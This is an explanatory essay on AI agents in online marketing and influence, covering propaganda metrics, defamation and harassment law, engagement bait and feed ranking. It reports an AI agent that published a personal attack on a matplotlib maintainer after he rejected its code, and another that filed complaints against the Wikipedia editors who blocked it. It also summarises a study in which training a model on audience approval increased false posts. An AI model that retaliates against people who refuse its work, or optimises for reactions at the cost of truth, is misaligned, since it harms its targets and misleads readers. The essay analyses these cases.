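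A Clemson University study suggests that changing minds may be the wrong measure of a propaganda campaign's effect. Two of the university's researchers, Patrick Warren and Darren Linvill, explain the study in *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026). They followed 11 false stories that a Russian campaign had planted about luxuries supposedly bought by Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, or his wife. Each story contained a word that people had almost never used alongside his name, such as "Cartier", so the researchers could count how often the two appeared together on X before and after the story came out. In the week after its release, the average story accounted for about 8 percent of all posts about Zelenskyy.

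Eight percent is a large share of the conversation about a wartime president. Linvill argues that such a campaign can work without persuading anyone, because politicians may mistake what people are talking about for what people think. But a keyword count includes posts that mock or deny the story, so the figure measures attention and may greatly overstate belief. The Russians also spread these stories through influencers with existing audiences, so their results show what a planted story can achieve once it reaches such people. An agent with a hundred new accounts and no followers would start without that reach.

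Brands' campaigns can do harm despite their low scores, because influencing a small market takes less reach. A government that wants to sway an election needs millions of readers, or a few very influential ones, while the bakery needs perhaps thirty new customers. If five invented neighbours recommended its rye loaf in a local food group with 400 members, the campaign would score a 1 on the Breakout Scale but could still take a good part of the town's trade from the baker across the road.

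## May an agent provoke or attack a named person for attention?

A new account can get noticed without invented supporters by drawing in someone who already has an audience. If the coffee grinder company's agent wants a television chef's attention, it can tag her, which means putting her account name in a post so that the platform notifies her. It can tease her about the instant coffee in her kitchen, or criticise her advice that all grinders work equally well. It can bait her, for example by asking every day why she is afraid to test the company's grinder, so that she must either answer or look evasive. It can also attack her with abuse or a falsehood, such as a claim that a rival pays for her opinions.

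Tagging the chef does little more than send her a notification, and criticism may help her viewers even if she hates it. Baiting is harder to judge because each post can be true and harmless on its own, even when the series is meant to wear her down. The false claim is the most likely to bring a lawsuit. An agent can move from teasing to attacking without anyone deciding that it should, particularly if it has learned that anger brings a larger audience.

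### What a famous person's attention is worth

If the chef replies, even angrily, the platform may show the exchange to people who had never heard of the company. If she has two million followers and one in a hundred sees her reply, the agent's one rude remark has reached 20,000 people.

An early AI case is Truth Terminal, a bot that the New Zealand designer Andy Ayrey released on X in 2024 to post crude jokes and gloomy musings. According to The Information, it had a few dozen followers until the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen followed it that summer and began to joke with it. In July the account posted that the two were discussing whether Andreessen would buy the bot and set it free. Ettinger recounts in *Is an AI that developed its own meme-based religion about to become* that Andreessen offered a grant instead, and the account replied with a list of wants that included $20,000 to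 $30,000 for "financial security". Protos' *Marc Andreessen gave an AI agent $50,000 of bitcoin* (2024) dates the payment to 9 July.

By October, the account had 63,400 followers. Strangers had created a joke cryptocurrency inspired by its posts, the account had promoted it, and traders had briefly valued it at hundreds of millions of dollars. The craze probably explains more of the growth than Andreessen's jokes do, but his posts first brought the account to people's attention.

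Andreessen approached Truth Terminal himself; it did not provoke him. *Truth Terminal* (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2024) presents the account as an autonomous chatbot that writes its own material. But Ayrey told Agnew, in *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, that he chooses among the model's possible continuations, so the account was less independent than that description suggests.

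### Roasts and consent

Companies teased people online long before they had agents to do it. In January 2017 the American burger chain Wendy's became famous for its "roasts", or comic insults, after its staff mocked a Twitter user who doubted that its beef was never frozen. The company later held a National Roast Day, when people and rival brands asked it to insult them.

Most people accept this kind of marketing, for good reasons. The targets have usually started the exchange or asked to be teased. The jokes are about burgers rather than people's private lives, and an employee who can tell a confident heckler from an upset customer reads each one before it goes out. This marketing therefore doesn't set a precedent for an agent that insults strangers overnight, with nobody reviewing its posts.

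Some agents have mainly insulted people who tag or mention them, and who presumably expect an insult. Solana Compass' *Dolos* (2026) describes Dolos the Bully, an agent that ran an X account from October 2024 and replied to people who mentioned it. Its creator deliberately made it rude by training it on more than a million posts about cryptocurrency and then rewarding the replies that got the most reactions. A token linked to it was worth over $130 million at its peak, but the account has not posted since January 2026. The training data in Hugging Face's *Xenobot bully* includes an instruction for another agent to "roast and make fun of people tagging you".

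That reasoning fails when one person asks for a roast of someone else. On 10 March 2026 an X user asked Grok, X's AI model, for a vulgar roast of Switzerland's finance minister, Karin Keller-Sutter, and Grok wrote an obscene post about her. Hirt and Luthi (2026) report in *Swiss finance minister sues for defamation over Grok-created post* that the user called it a "harmless technical exercise" and deleted it within two days. The minister filed a criminal complaint for defamation and insult, and asked prosecutors to consider the people responsible at X as well. Prosecutors in Bern then opened an investigation, according to Swissinfo's *Criminal investigation launched after Swiss minister's chatbot misogyny complaint*. A law professor cited in World Radio Switzerland's *Karin Keller-Sutter looks to sue Grok* thinks the user is more likely to be prosecuted than the platform.

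Grok was doing what a user asked, not going after a politician for attention. There are few documented cases of agents doing that in 2025 and 2026, perhaps because operators rarely try it or because celebrities ignore the attempts as they do other messages from strangers. The agents that a US official attributed to the Israeli company IntelEye posted for and against Benjamin Netanyahu, but they were addressing voters, not trying to get him to respond. The best-documented attack by an agent was on someone much less famous.

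### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

Scott Shambaugh is an engineer who helps maintain matplotlib, a free program for drawing charts that people download about 130 million times a month. He and the other volunteers decide which changes from outsiders to accept. Because they had received so much poor code written with AI, they required every submission to involve a human who understood the changes.

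Shambaugh (2026) recounts in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that an account called MJ Rathbun submitted a change in February 2026 to make the program slightly faster. The account belonged to an AI agent that ran on OpenClaw, free software for operating agents on one's own computer. The project had set this task aside for beginners. Shambaugh had found the possible improvement and measured it himself, and he says writing it up for a newcomer took him longer than making the change would have. He closed the agent's request. The maintainers later dropped the idea because the gain was fragile and depended on the machine.

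The agent responded with a post of about 1,100 words on its own blog, "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story", and linked to it in the discussion of the rejected code. It had gone through Shambaugh's past contributions to argue that he was a hypocrite, and had searched the web for personal information about him. It accused him of prejudice against AI and claimed he had refused the code because he felt threatened and wanted to protect "his little fiefdom". It also invented some details. In a second post it drew lessons from the dispute, including "Research is weaponizable" and "Fight back". It later published an apology, but the attack stayed online.

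About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw took the agent's side, usually where someone had linked to its blog rather than to his account of events. His count is informal and he was the target, but it suggests that the post persuaded readers who saw nothing else. The technology site Ars Technica then covered the story using quotations that an AI tool had made up and attributed to Shambaugh. The site withdrew the article and its reporter apologised.

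### What the operator disclosed

Six days after the attack, the operator came forward anonymously, and Shambaugh published their statement. The operator called the agent a social experiment to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. They had told it to find and fix bugs, set its own reminders and blog often, so that they could read the blog instead of receiving messages. When it reported that someone had commented on its work, they usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me". They denied ordering the attack or reading it beforehand. After the agent told them about the angry reaction, they wrote only that it should "act more professional".

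The operator also shared the file that defined the agent's personality, which OpenClaw calls its soul document. The file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions to have strong opinions, support free speech, and not let "humans or AI bully or intimidate you". Under the heading "The Only Real Rule" were instructions not to be an asshole and not to leak private information, with everything else declared "fair game". The file contained no instruction to attack anyone and none of the elaborate tricks people use to get around a model's safety training. The agent was free to edit the file.

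Shambaugh weighed three explanations:

| Explanation | His odds | Main evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent wrote and published the attack without instruction or approval | 75% | The account was active day and night for 59 hours; long posts followed each other too fast for a person to have written them; the agent apologised and attacked nobody else |
| The operator ordered the attack, or saw it coming and approved | 20% | The operator could send messages throughout, waited six days and stayed anonymous; the only activity logs cover GitHub, the site that hosts the code |
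| A person wrote it and posed as an agent | 5% | Nobody had seen such an attack before, and people often pose as agents on Moltbook, a social network for agents |

These odds are one well-informed man's judgement, not a calculation. The 59 hours are strong evidence that software ran the account, but the attack took only an hour or two of them. Shambaugh accepts in an interview (Weiss, 2026, *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*) that someone could have steered the agent for part of the time.

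Even if the agent acted alone, it is unclear who made it so combative. Misspellings such as "Your a scientific programming God!" suggest a human author, while other lines read like AI writing. The operator says they don't know when "Don't stand down" and the line about free speech were added to the file. Shambaugh suspects the operator wrote some of the file and the agent added the rest.

Nobody has publicly established who the operator is or whether the file is genuine. The operator switched between models from several companies, so it isn't known which model produced the attack. One sentence in the operator's statement literally means that they told the agent "what to say or how to respond", but the context suggests that they left out a "not".

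Shambaugh argues that it makes little difference to the rest of us whether the operator ordered the post or the agent wrote it unasked. In the first case, he says, people now have an easy tool for harassment, and in the second, agents will attack whoever stands in their way. He is right that the target is harmed either way, but the difference matters for prevention. A rule against ordering attacks would achieve nothing if the agent wrote the post unasked, while a rule that someone must read any post about a named person before it is published would have given the operator a chance to stop it in either case.

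### The agent that complained about Wikipedia's editors

The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* describes an AI agent that began writing Wikipedia articles about AI safety and forecasting in the first week of March 2026, using an account called TomWikiAssist. Volunteers who check new articles recognised AI writing and flagged it on 6 March. The agent then admitted on its user page that it was an AI. One editor posted a string of characters designed to make Claude, the model the agent ran on, stop responding. Another blocked the account despite the disclosure, because Wikipedia's rules forbade using AI to write new articles from scratch.

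Some days later, the editor who had blocked the agent asked what its purpose had been. The agent answered at length and gave what it said was its operator's full name, which nobody had asked for. An editor tried the string again, but it no longer worked, apparently because the operator had changed the code. The agent then wrote a formal complaint on its talk page. It accused the editor of incivility for calling it a "clanker", a slur for robots, and of harassment for using the string. It asked uninvolved editors to take up the case.

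Wikipedia's editors responded by removing the agent's access to the talk page, and it moved to its own blog. There it called the block fair but portrayed the editors as hostile. 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* quotes its complaint about being "interrogated about whether I was real enough to have made those choices".

The operator was Bryan Jacobs, chief technology officer of the financial firm Covexent. According to Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the 'I'm Being Censored' Playbook*, he deployed the agent because he thought Wikipedia lacked articles on important subjects. Particle News' *Wikipedia Blocks AI Agent as Editors Enforce New Ban on LLM-Written Text* (2026) reports that he said he might have suggested the agent write about the episode. The blog post is therefore poor evidence that agents retaliate on their own.

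The complaint was also much milder than the attack on Shambaugh, and a human editor would have been entitled to object to insults. But an agent can produce complaints with almost no effort, while volunteers have to use their free time to read them.

Both agents turned on people who had refused their work, Shambaugh in one case and Wikipedia editors in the other. None of these people were celebrities, and neither agent was running a brand campaign or seeking a famous person's followers. But brand agents will meet refusals too, such as an influencer who declines a free grinder, a moderator who deletes a post or a reviewer who gives two stars. These people rarely have a press office. Shambaugh thinks he was unusually well prepared, since he knew at once that he was dealing with an agent and could spend hours that day writing his reply.

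### Defamation and "actual malice"

In the United States, someone suing for defamation generally has to prove that the defendant was at fault in publishing a false statement of fact about them that harmed their reputation. Insults and opinions don't usually count, and they made up much of MJ Rathbun's post. For example, "It's insecurity, plain and simple" is a guess about Shambaugh's motives that readers can judge for themselves. Shambaugh called the post defamatory in February, but he told Weiss in March that he did not think it libellous, because the untrue parts were not seriously damaging.

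How much fault the target must prove depends on who the target is. A private person usually needs to show only negligence. Under *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964) and later cases, public officials and public figures must prove "actual malice", which means that the publisher knew the statement was false, or seriously doubted it and published it anyway, whether or not spite was involved. They must prove this with clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases. Under *Hutchinson v. Proxmire* (1979), an attacker can't turn the victim into a public figure through the attack itself, so the publicity that followed the attack on Shambaugh should not have made him a public figure for a lawsuit about it.

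The actual malice test assumes that somebody had a view about whether the statement was true. Suppose the grinder company's agent invents a story that a rival pays the chef, and publishes it before anyone at the company reads it. Nobody there believed or doubted the story, and the law does not treat a language model as having knowledge. Law, disrupted's *Defamation and AI* describes AI output as hard to fit into rules about intent and recklessness. An operator who doesn't read its agent's posts is therefore best protected against defamation claims by famous people, who are also the most profitable targets.

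The best-known American ruling on AI defamation came in a case against a model developer, OpenAI. The radio host Mark Walters sued the company after ChatGPT gave a journalist an invented allegation that he had embezzled money. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025. *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* (Tedone, 2026) sets out the court's three separate grounds: a reader in the journalist's position could not reasonably have taken the output as fact, Walters had shown neither negligence nor actual malice, and he had not established damages.

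The ruling would help the grinder company less than it helped OpenAI. ChatGPT warns its users about errors, but people who see a brand's post get no such warning. The court also refused to find a publisher negligent merely for knowing that it can make mistakes. It reasoned, in a passage quoted in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* (Goldman, 2025), that OpenAI could otherwise not run ChatGPT at all, however careful it was. But the operator of a brand account can take the obvious precaution of reading what the agent writes about people.

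A public figure would have a better case if the operator had told the agent to make things up. Complaining to the company might also help. Courts normally look at what the publisher knew at the time of publication, so leaving an old post online may not be enough, but the company would take a much greater risk if its agent repeated the story after the chef's lawyer had written to deny it. The chef could also argue that the company had deliberately avoided learning the truth, which the Supreme Court accepts as evidence of actual malice. A simple failure to check is not enough, and it is an open question which of the two applies to an operator who arranges never to read the posts. The Dallas Bar Association's *Headnotes March 2026* (2026) notes that courts have yet to settle what counts as actual malice when someone republishes AI output, and suggests that future plaintiffs may sue whoever wrote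 the prompts.

Other countries make it easier to sue. English law has no actual malice requirement for public figures. The claimant must show serious harm, but a publisher who defends a statement as true must prove it. *When AI Speaks for Itself*, by the law firm Bennett Jones, suggests that in Canada, people who give an agent goals or rules that make it more likely to defame could be liable themselves.

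The target has to find the operator before any of this matters. Shambaugh told Weiss that he would first have had to subpoena GitHub for an email address, then subpoena the email provider, and hope that this led to a name. This is an obstacle when the agent is anonymous, but not when its account carries a company's name.

### Harassment

Messages can amount to harassment even if they are all true. Britain's Protection from Harassment Act 1997 covers a course of conduct that the person responsible knows, or ought to know, amounts to harassment, and two incidents can be enough. The "ought to know" standard suits unsupervised agents well, because an operator can't escape it by not monitoring the agent. The main US federal cyberstalking law requires intent to harass, intimidate or otherwise harm the victim. It also requires a course of conduct, so a single blog post would not qualify.

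Platforms ban targeted abuse and can enforce the ban without proving intent. X's limit on unsolicited automated replies would also stop the agent from sending the chef its daily question. But these rules apply only on the platforms themselves, and both MJ Rathbun and TomWikiAssist published their grievances on their own blogs.

### Using a name to sell

A friendly mention can also be unlawful if it uses the person to advertise something. Many US states recognise a right of publicity, which lets people control the commercial use of their name and likeness. New York forbids using a living person's name or picture for advertising without written consent. In 2014 the drugstore chain Duane Reade tweeted a genuine photograph of the actress Katherine Heigl leaving one of its shops with its bags, with a friendly remark that even she couldn't resist the shop. She sued for $6 million, and the two sides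 settled.

Praising a named person can also carry legal risk, even when the praise is unrelated to the product. When the basketball player Michael Jordan entered the Hall of Fame, a supermarket chain congratulated him on a full page of a commemorative magazine and included its logo and slogan. A federal appeals court held in 2014 that the page was commercial speech rather than a purely editorial tribute.

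An agent that looks for famous people to congratulate or tease could make this mistake every day. News, commentary and parody have much more protection, but a brand would find that protection harder to claim because its account posts to sell. States differ on whether the company must have known about the use. California's statute covers a person who "knowingly" uses a name or likeness, while in New York a victim can recover ordinary damages without proving knowledge. A grinder company that never read the tweet about the chef would therefore have a better argument in California than in New York.

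### Should agents leave named people alone?

A simple rule would forbid agents to mention people who have not addressed them first. It would stop agents from tagging and baiting celebrities, and software could enforce it fairly reliably for account names. But it might not have prevented the attack on Shambaugh, since he had already responded to MJ Rathbun by closing its request, and it might not have covered the Wikipedia editors, who had been talking to TomWikiAssist for days. The rule would have to distinguish between answering a person, which MJ Rathbun could reasonably do in the discussion of its code, and publishing an article about them.

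The rule would also block useful criticism. In 2021 a Twitter bot began responding to British employers' cheerful posts about International Women's Day with the official figures on how much less they paid women than men. The employers hadn't invited it, but the figures were accurate and the public had an interest in them. A ban limited to individuals would allow this bot, since it named organisations, but would still stop an agent that posts how each senator voted.

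Satire would suffer even more, because few politicians would agree to be mocked. In *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988), the Supreme Court unanimously protected a crude parody of the preacher Jerry Falwell, even though it was plainly meant to offend him. A US law against unprompted mentions would cover much speech like this and very probably violate the First Amendment. Companies and platforms are free to adopt the rule themselves.

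A brand loses little by barring its agent from naming people. The grinder company can sell grinders without mentioning the chef, and if she says something false about its product, an employee can check the facts and approve a reply. Satirists and campaign groups need to name people to do their work, so a ban would restrict them far more than a requirement that someone read each post about a person before the agent publishes it, which would only slow them down.

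Human approval doesn't guarantee a decent post. People write cruel posts too, and the Zurich researchers said they had read every comment in which their agent posed as a victim of abuse. But approval does give a court someone's state of mind to examine. An operator who has read and approved the story about the chef's secret payments can't argue that nobody considered whether it was true.

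## What is engagement baiting, and why would an agent do it?

Engagement baiting is posting just to get reactions, and it usually doesn't involve a named person. An agent doesn't need instructions to do it. If its program reports only likes and replies, the agent may well learn to bait by trial and error.

### Asking, withholding and provoking

The simplest kind of engagement bait asks for a reaction directly. Meta's *Engagement Bait*, one of its rules on which Facebook posts to show less, covers posts that explicitly request votes, shares, comments, tags, likes or other reactions. The coffee grinder company's agent could quickly write many such requests, such as "press the heart for espresso and the laughing face for filter", "share if you can't start the day without coffee", "type YES if you agree" or "tag a friend who still buys it ready ground". The reader gains nothing by responding,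 but each reaction may put the post in front of more people.

The rule exempts requests with a specific purpose, such as finding a missing person, raising money or sharing a petition. It also allows posts that ask people to show whether they support an issue. When Facebook began to demote bait, it promised not to demote posts that ask for advice or recommendations, according to *Fighting Engagement Bait on Facebook* (Silverman and Huang, 2017), which gives "LIKE this if you're an Aries!" as an example of bait.

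Other posts withhold information to get clicks. Meta's *Clickbait Links* covers posts that create misleading expectations about a linked page, for instance by leaving out the main fact, using phrases such as "You won't believe..." or writing in capitals. Facebook calls video titles that do the same "watchbait". Search Engine Land's *Facebook warns publishers to avoid ‘watchbait’ tactics* reproduces one of Facebook's examples, "And then his GF did this!!!"

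Neither of these rules mentions anger. A post declaring that people who put milk in coffee have no taste makes no request and withholds no information, yet it may get more replies than any of the others. Such "ragebait" is hard to define because plenty of accurate news makes people angry too. The difference is the poster's motive, which readers can't see. In *One of X’s most notorious ragebaiters explains how the outrage business earned* (Roytburg, 2026), Robby Lefkowitz, a well-known ragebaiter on X, says that he stands by about 80 percent of his posts and that the rest are meant to "get the people going". When an agent writes the posts, they may all express opinions that nobody holds.

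### Ranking by predicted reactions

Bait works because large platforms rank posts by how people are likely to react. TikTok explains that its system estimates the probability that a viewer will like, share, comment on or skip each video, combines the estimates into one score and shows the videos with the highest scores. A simple version of such a score looks like this:

score = *a* × P(like) + *b* × P(reply) + *c* × P(share) − *d* × P(hide)

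P stands for probability, and the platform chooses the weights *a* to *d*. A reply that says "you're an idiot" counts towards P(reply) just as a thoughtful one does, unless the platform distinguishes between them.

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports an audit of Twitter that measured what this kind of ranking favours. At the time, Twitter's algorithm predicted ten types of engagement, including replies and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes. In February 2023 the researchers recruited 806 American users, who installed a browser extension that recorded the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts each person followed. Participants then rated the tweets from both sets in random order.

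People who enjoy angry accounts tend to follow them, so an angry feed doesn't by itself show that the algorithm is responsible. Comparing the algorithm's selection with the chronological tweets largely solves this problem, because the chronological tweets show what people would have seen just from the accounts they chose to follow.

These differences are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely ratings of the chronological tweets varied. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. The algorithm's tweets expressed more anger than the chronological ones, by 0.47 standard deviations overall and 0.75 among political tweets. They were also more hostile to the other political side (0.24) and left readers feeling worse about that side (0.17).

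Milli and colleagues asked participants whether they wanted to see more tweets like the ones they were shown. Participants rated the algorithm's selection only 0.06 standard deviations higher than the chronological one, and they rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than the chronological timeline's. Yet Twitter's internal tests had found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm than without it.

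The researchers then picked the ten tweets each person most wanted to see from the roughly twenty that person had rated. This selection was less angry and less hostile, but nearly all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on opponents stayed about as common. Asking people what they want may therefore not get rid of ragebait, since a brand's fans may say they like seeing it mock a rival.

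The audit's participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, the researchers left out adverts, and X has since changed its algorithm. The short-term effects on readers may also fade, since a separate experiment on Facebook and Instagram found no significant effect of ranking on hostility between political camps over up to three months. Still, if angry posts travel further, an agent that learns from its engagement counts has a reason to write them, even if they don't change readers' politics.

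### What platforms do to the reach and pay of bait

In *Why Meta is paying for controversial content*, Cinque (2026) separates three decisions about a Facebook post: whether it may stay online, how widely it circulates and whether it earns money. The distinction is useful for the other platforms too, because they usually leave bait online but restrict its reach or earnings.

Facebook has shown engagement bait less since December 2017, when it also began to demote pages more heavily if they use it repeatedly. Staff sorted hundreds of thousands of posts to train the detection model. Facebook later extended the policy to comments, so an agent can't avoid it by posting a plain tip and putting "tag a friend" in a comment. According to Meta's *Content Distribution Guidelines* (2025), the company dropped fourteen of its demotion rules in July 2025, including those on ad farms and on posts with suspicious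 virality, but kept the rules on engagement bait and clickbait links.

Facebook's payments can give creators a reason to use engagement bait. Facebook (2026) says it paid creators nearly $3 billion in 2025. The amount depends mainly on "qualified views", which exclude repeat views and views shorter than five seconds. Reactions, comments and shares can boost a post's distribution, which brings more views and more money. On the same page, Facebook tells creators to avoid engagement bait, such as "watch till the end" when the ending isn't worth the wait. Creators who follow this advice give up reactions that might have raised their income, but they can't work out by how much because, as Cinque notes, Meta doesn't publish the weights.

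Some people already do this as a job, without needing opinions about what they post. Cinque describes "meme factories" in Indonesia, India and China that post to groups supporting the Australian party One Nation without really knowing who its leader, Pauline Hanson, is. An agent could do the same work for less money.

X influences what accounts post mainly through pay. PPC Land reports that X once paid for total engagement, including replies, but later switched to paying for views by paying subscribers in their home feeds. Starting a quarrel therefore no longer earns money directly, but it can still do so indirectly, because the ranking algorithm decides how many people see the post. Roytburg reports that Lefkowitz has earned $80,000 and typically makes $3,000 to $10,000 a month from X.

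In July 2026, the same month he announced X's removal of reply bots, Nikita Bier set a limit on direct requests for engagement. Social Media Today quotes him as saying that accounts which make three or more such requests, for example "I'll follow everyone who replies", would lose their pay and be referred to the policy team for suspension. He said that Grok had become better at catching them. X had already cut payments for clickbait. TechRepublic's *X Cuts Clickbait Payouts and Exposes a Creator Program Problem* describes that cut as a way to penalise clickbait without changing the feed or removing posts.

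In September, X replaced the whole payment scheme with its *Original Content Rewards Program*, which still forbids repeatedly asking people to like, reply, bookmark, follow or repost. It also denies payment for misleading content and for anything "created or posted using automated means". Read literally, that excludes every post an agent publishes, even a useful one from a labelled account. But losing these payments would not deter the grinder company, because it is only looking for customers.

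According to The Next Web, LinkedIn keeps engagement bait and recycled "thought leadership" out of its recommendations, though the poster's direct connections can still see them. LinkedIn said its system correctly flagged generic content 94 percent of the time in early tests, but we can't tell from that figure how many good posts it flagged by mistake. Sociallyin reports that LinkedIn announced in November 2026 that it was also showing fewer low-value comments in the "Most relevant" view.

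TikTok's rules (2024) excluded posts from For You, its main recommendation feed, if they tried to trick or manipulate people into raising a creator's likes, views or other counts. The wording may have changed, since TikTok's *Community Guidelines* (2026) announced a new version for 24 September. The blogger luxurylife (2026) reports in *Why Content Creation Is No Longer Easy Money* that TikTok and YouTube have moved from paying for raw views towards paying for measures such as originality and retention (how long people keep watching). Paying for retention discourages empty videos, but it also gives creators a reason to hold back useful information until the end.

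### Posting until something works

An agent loses almost nothing when a post fails, whereas a human writer loses the hour spent on it, so an agent can publish large numbers of posts to raise the chance that a few become popular. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues, 2025) compares this to opening a combination lock by trying every combination.

In June 2025 Stanusch and colleagues examined the top 30 search results for 13 hashtags on TikTok and Instagram in Spain, Germany and Poland. About a quarter of the TikTok results contained AI-generated imagery, and accounts that specialised in automatically producing such material had posted over 80 percent of it. On Instagram, only 13 posts among the top results contained AI-generated imagery. The researchers call the specialised accounts "Agentic AI Accounts", but an outsider can't easily tell an agent from a person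 with an image generator and a scheduler. Search results may also differ from what people see in their feeds.

LinkedIn has the same problem with text. In July 2026, the detection company Pangram found that more than 40 percent of the site's long posts were written entirely by AI (Rogelberg, 2026, *Over 1 million people clicked LinkedIn’s ‘seems like AI slop’ button*). LinkedIn accounted for nearly two-thirds of the AI content Pangram flagged across sites that included Medium, X and Substack. Pangram sells its detector, so it has a commercial interest in these figures. AI-written posts also aren't necessarily bait or the work of agents. Many probably came from people who gave a chatbot a few notes and pasted in the result.

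LinkedIn responded at the end of July by adding a button that lets readers mark a post as "Seems like AI slop". More than a million people clicked it in the first two weeks. LinkedIn also said that views of posts it had itself classified as slop fell by 40 percent in a few weeks. According to Fortune, it also blocks hundreds of thousands of automated comment attempts every day.

A million people is less than 0.1% of LinkedIn's 1.3 billion registered users, but their clicks provide information that likes don't. The platform receives that information, but the agent that wrote the post may never see it. An agent that sees likes but not readers' irritation will tend to overestimate how well its engagement bait works.

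### "Moloch's Bargain"

Trial and error may change the language model itself, as well as fill a memory file with bad advice. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested what happens when developers train a model on an audience's approval. The title refers to an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, in which the god Moloch stands for competition that leaves everyone worse off.

The researchers used two small models that anyone can download, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B. For the social media task, each model was told to read a news article and write competing posts about it while staying truthful. Twenty simulated readers, each played by the language model GPT-4o-mini using a short biography, commented on the posts and chose the one they preferred. The researchers then trained the model that wrote the posts on the majority's choice. In a second version, they also trained it to predict the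 readers' comments, which gave some indication of why a post had won.

The researchers trained on 1,024 articles and tested on another 1,024. They used GPT-4o to check the resulting posts for false information and encouragement of unsafe behaviour.

| Model and training | Contests won against the untrained model | False posts, before and after | Unsafe encouragement, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
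| Qwen, winning posts only | 55.4% | 1.66% → 3.97% | 1.60% → 1.69% |
| Qwen, winning posts and comments | 57.5% | 1.66% → 4.79% | 1.60% → 1.86% |
| Llama, winning posts only | 52.8% | 7.78% → 6.64% | 0.98% → 1.24% |
| Llama, winning posts and comments | 52.4% | 7.78% → 5.53% | 0.98% → 1.37% |

According to the paper's summary, a 7.5 percent boost in engagement came with 188.6 percent more disinformation. Both numbers come from the second row. The 7.5 percent means the trained model won 57.5 percent of its contests, rather than the 50 percent expected from an equal match. The study did not count likes or replies. For Llama, training for approval made false posts less common.

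One of the false posts was about a bombing in Quetta, Pakistan. The article reported at least 78 deaths. The untrained model gave no number, but a trained one wrote that the attack had killed 80. The higher number is unlikely to have made the post more appealing. Readers may have preferred posts with precise figures, and a model that learns to include more figures will get more of them wrong. One example can't establish this, but it would explain how falsehoods can increase even when training doesn't reward lying itself.

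The simulated audience is the weakest part of the study. El and Zou repeated the experiment with readers described by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a town, instead of by biographies. False posts still rose from 2.70 to 4.79 percent in Qwen when it learned from comments, but they fell in the other three combinations of model and training method. So the result depends on how the readers are described, even when the same language model simulates all of them.

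Real readers also know things that aren't in the article, and they can reply that a number is wrong or stop following the account. El and Zou accept that this might reduce the problem. In their one test with real people, participants chose between product descriptions and preferred the trained Llama's version in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2 percent. This is close to what the simulation predicted, but the test covered only sales copy, and participants said what they would be more likely to buy without actually buying anything.

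The fact-checking was also automated. The researchers reviewed 20 of the checker's verdicts on social media posts by hand and found that it had wrongly flagged one of ten posts as false and wrongly cleared one of another ten. The sample is tiny, but if the checker missed falsehoods at anything like that rate, the true share of false posts would be well above the figures in the table.

Most brand agents learn from notes in a memory file rather than through training. The operator can open the file and delete the line "insults do well", which isn't possible with a trained model. Companies can still choose to train one, though. OpenAI's service blocked El and Zou from training a model on election material, but they met no comparable barrier for sales or engagement.

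### What a penalty for annoying people would do

In this example with invented figures, the grinder company's agent tries three posts, and each reaches 10,000 people. The first is a plain tip about cleaning the grinder. The second asks people to tag a friend who still buys ready-ground coffee, and the third insults the chief executive of a rival firm. Some readers reply, and a few hide the post so they won't see it again.

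| Post | Replies | Hides | Score on replies alone | Score if each hide costs 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain tip | 200 | 5 | 200 | 100 |
| "Tag a friend" | 500 | 15 | 500 | 200 |
| Insult | 900 | 60 | 900 | −300 |

An agent that counts only replies will learn to insult people. If it also subtracts 20 points each time someone hides a post, the insulting post drops to last place, but a "tag a friend" post ranks first, with twice the score of a post that offers a tip. The agent still selects bait, though the operator might think the penalty has solved the problem.

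A heavier penalty helps only within a narrow range. If each hide costs *p* points, the tip scores 200 − 5*p* and "tag a friend" scores 500 − 15*p*. The tip scores higher once *p* is above 30. Above 40, though, the tip's score is negative, and an agent that can score zero by not posting would do better to do that. The operator would have to set the penalty between 30 and 40, and that range would change with other posts or another audience.

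But people rarely hide posts. Even the insult led only 60 people in 10,000 to hide it, and someone who finds "tag a friend" tiresome will usually just scroll on, which counts as neutral in the score.

Rivals can also exploit a penalty. In *I Was Targeted by a Hostile Crypto Spambot Swarm*, the journalist Iain Overton describes dozens of accounts that replied to his posts on X and then immediately blocked him, after which his engagement fell. Another target told him that mass blocking makes the algorithm suppress the blocked account. Overton couldn't prove that the blocking caused the drop or was meant to. In the example above, though, a competitor could use 20 fake accounts to hide the harmless tip, which would lower its score from 100 to −300, the same as the insult's.

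### Bait and good copywriting

Every competent advertiser tries to get a reaction. "Guess what's back on Saturday" is a teaser, but if the bakery names the rye loaf in the next line, readers wait only about a second for the answer. Facebook's advice sensibly accepts "watch till the end" when the ending is meaningful and relevant to the viewer, so whether a video with that phrase is bait depends on how it ends.

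Questions are harder to judge. The LinkedIn agent Kyle Law asked its readers, "What's your hardest hiring experience?" A manager who wanted to learn from the answers could have asked the same thing. The question is bait if people only count the answers, but the text alone can't show whether that is the case. An operator can check before posting by asking who at the company will read the replies.

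Most engagement bait is legal. Asking people to "tag a friend" deceives nobody, and the Federal Trade Commission's rule against fake followers and likes doesn't apply, because the people who react to bait are real. A post that insults everyone who takes milk in their coffee expresses an opinion. A law against provocative posts would also apply to newspapers, comedians and campaigners, so in the United States it would face the same First Amendment objection as a ban on naming people.

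Bait is unlawful mainly when its promise is false. "Share this to win a grinder" is a false advert if there is no grinder to win, and the EU's list of banned practices includes offering a competition without awarding the prizes. A link advertising half-price grinders that leads to full-price ones is deceptive even if most visitors notice before they pay.

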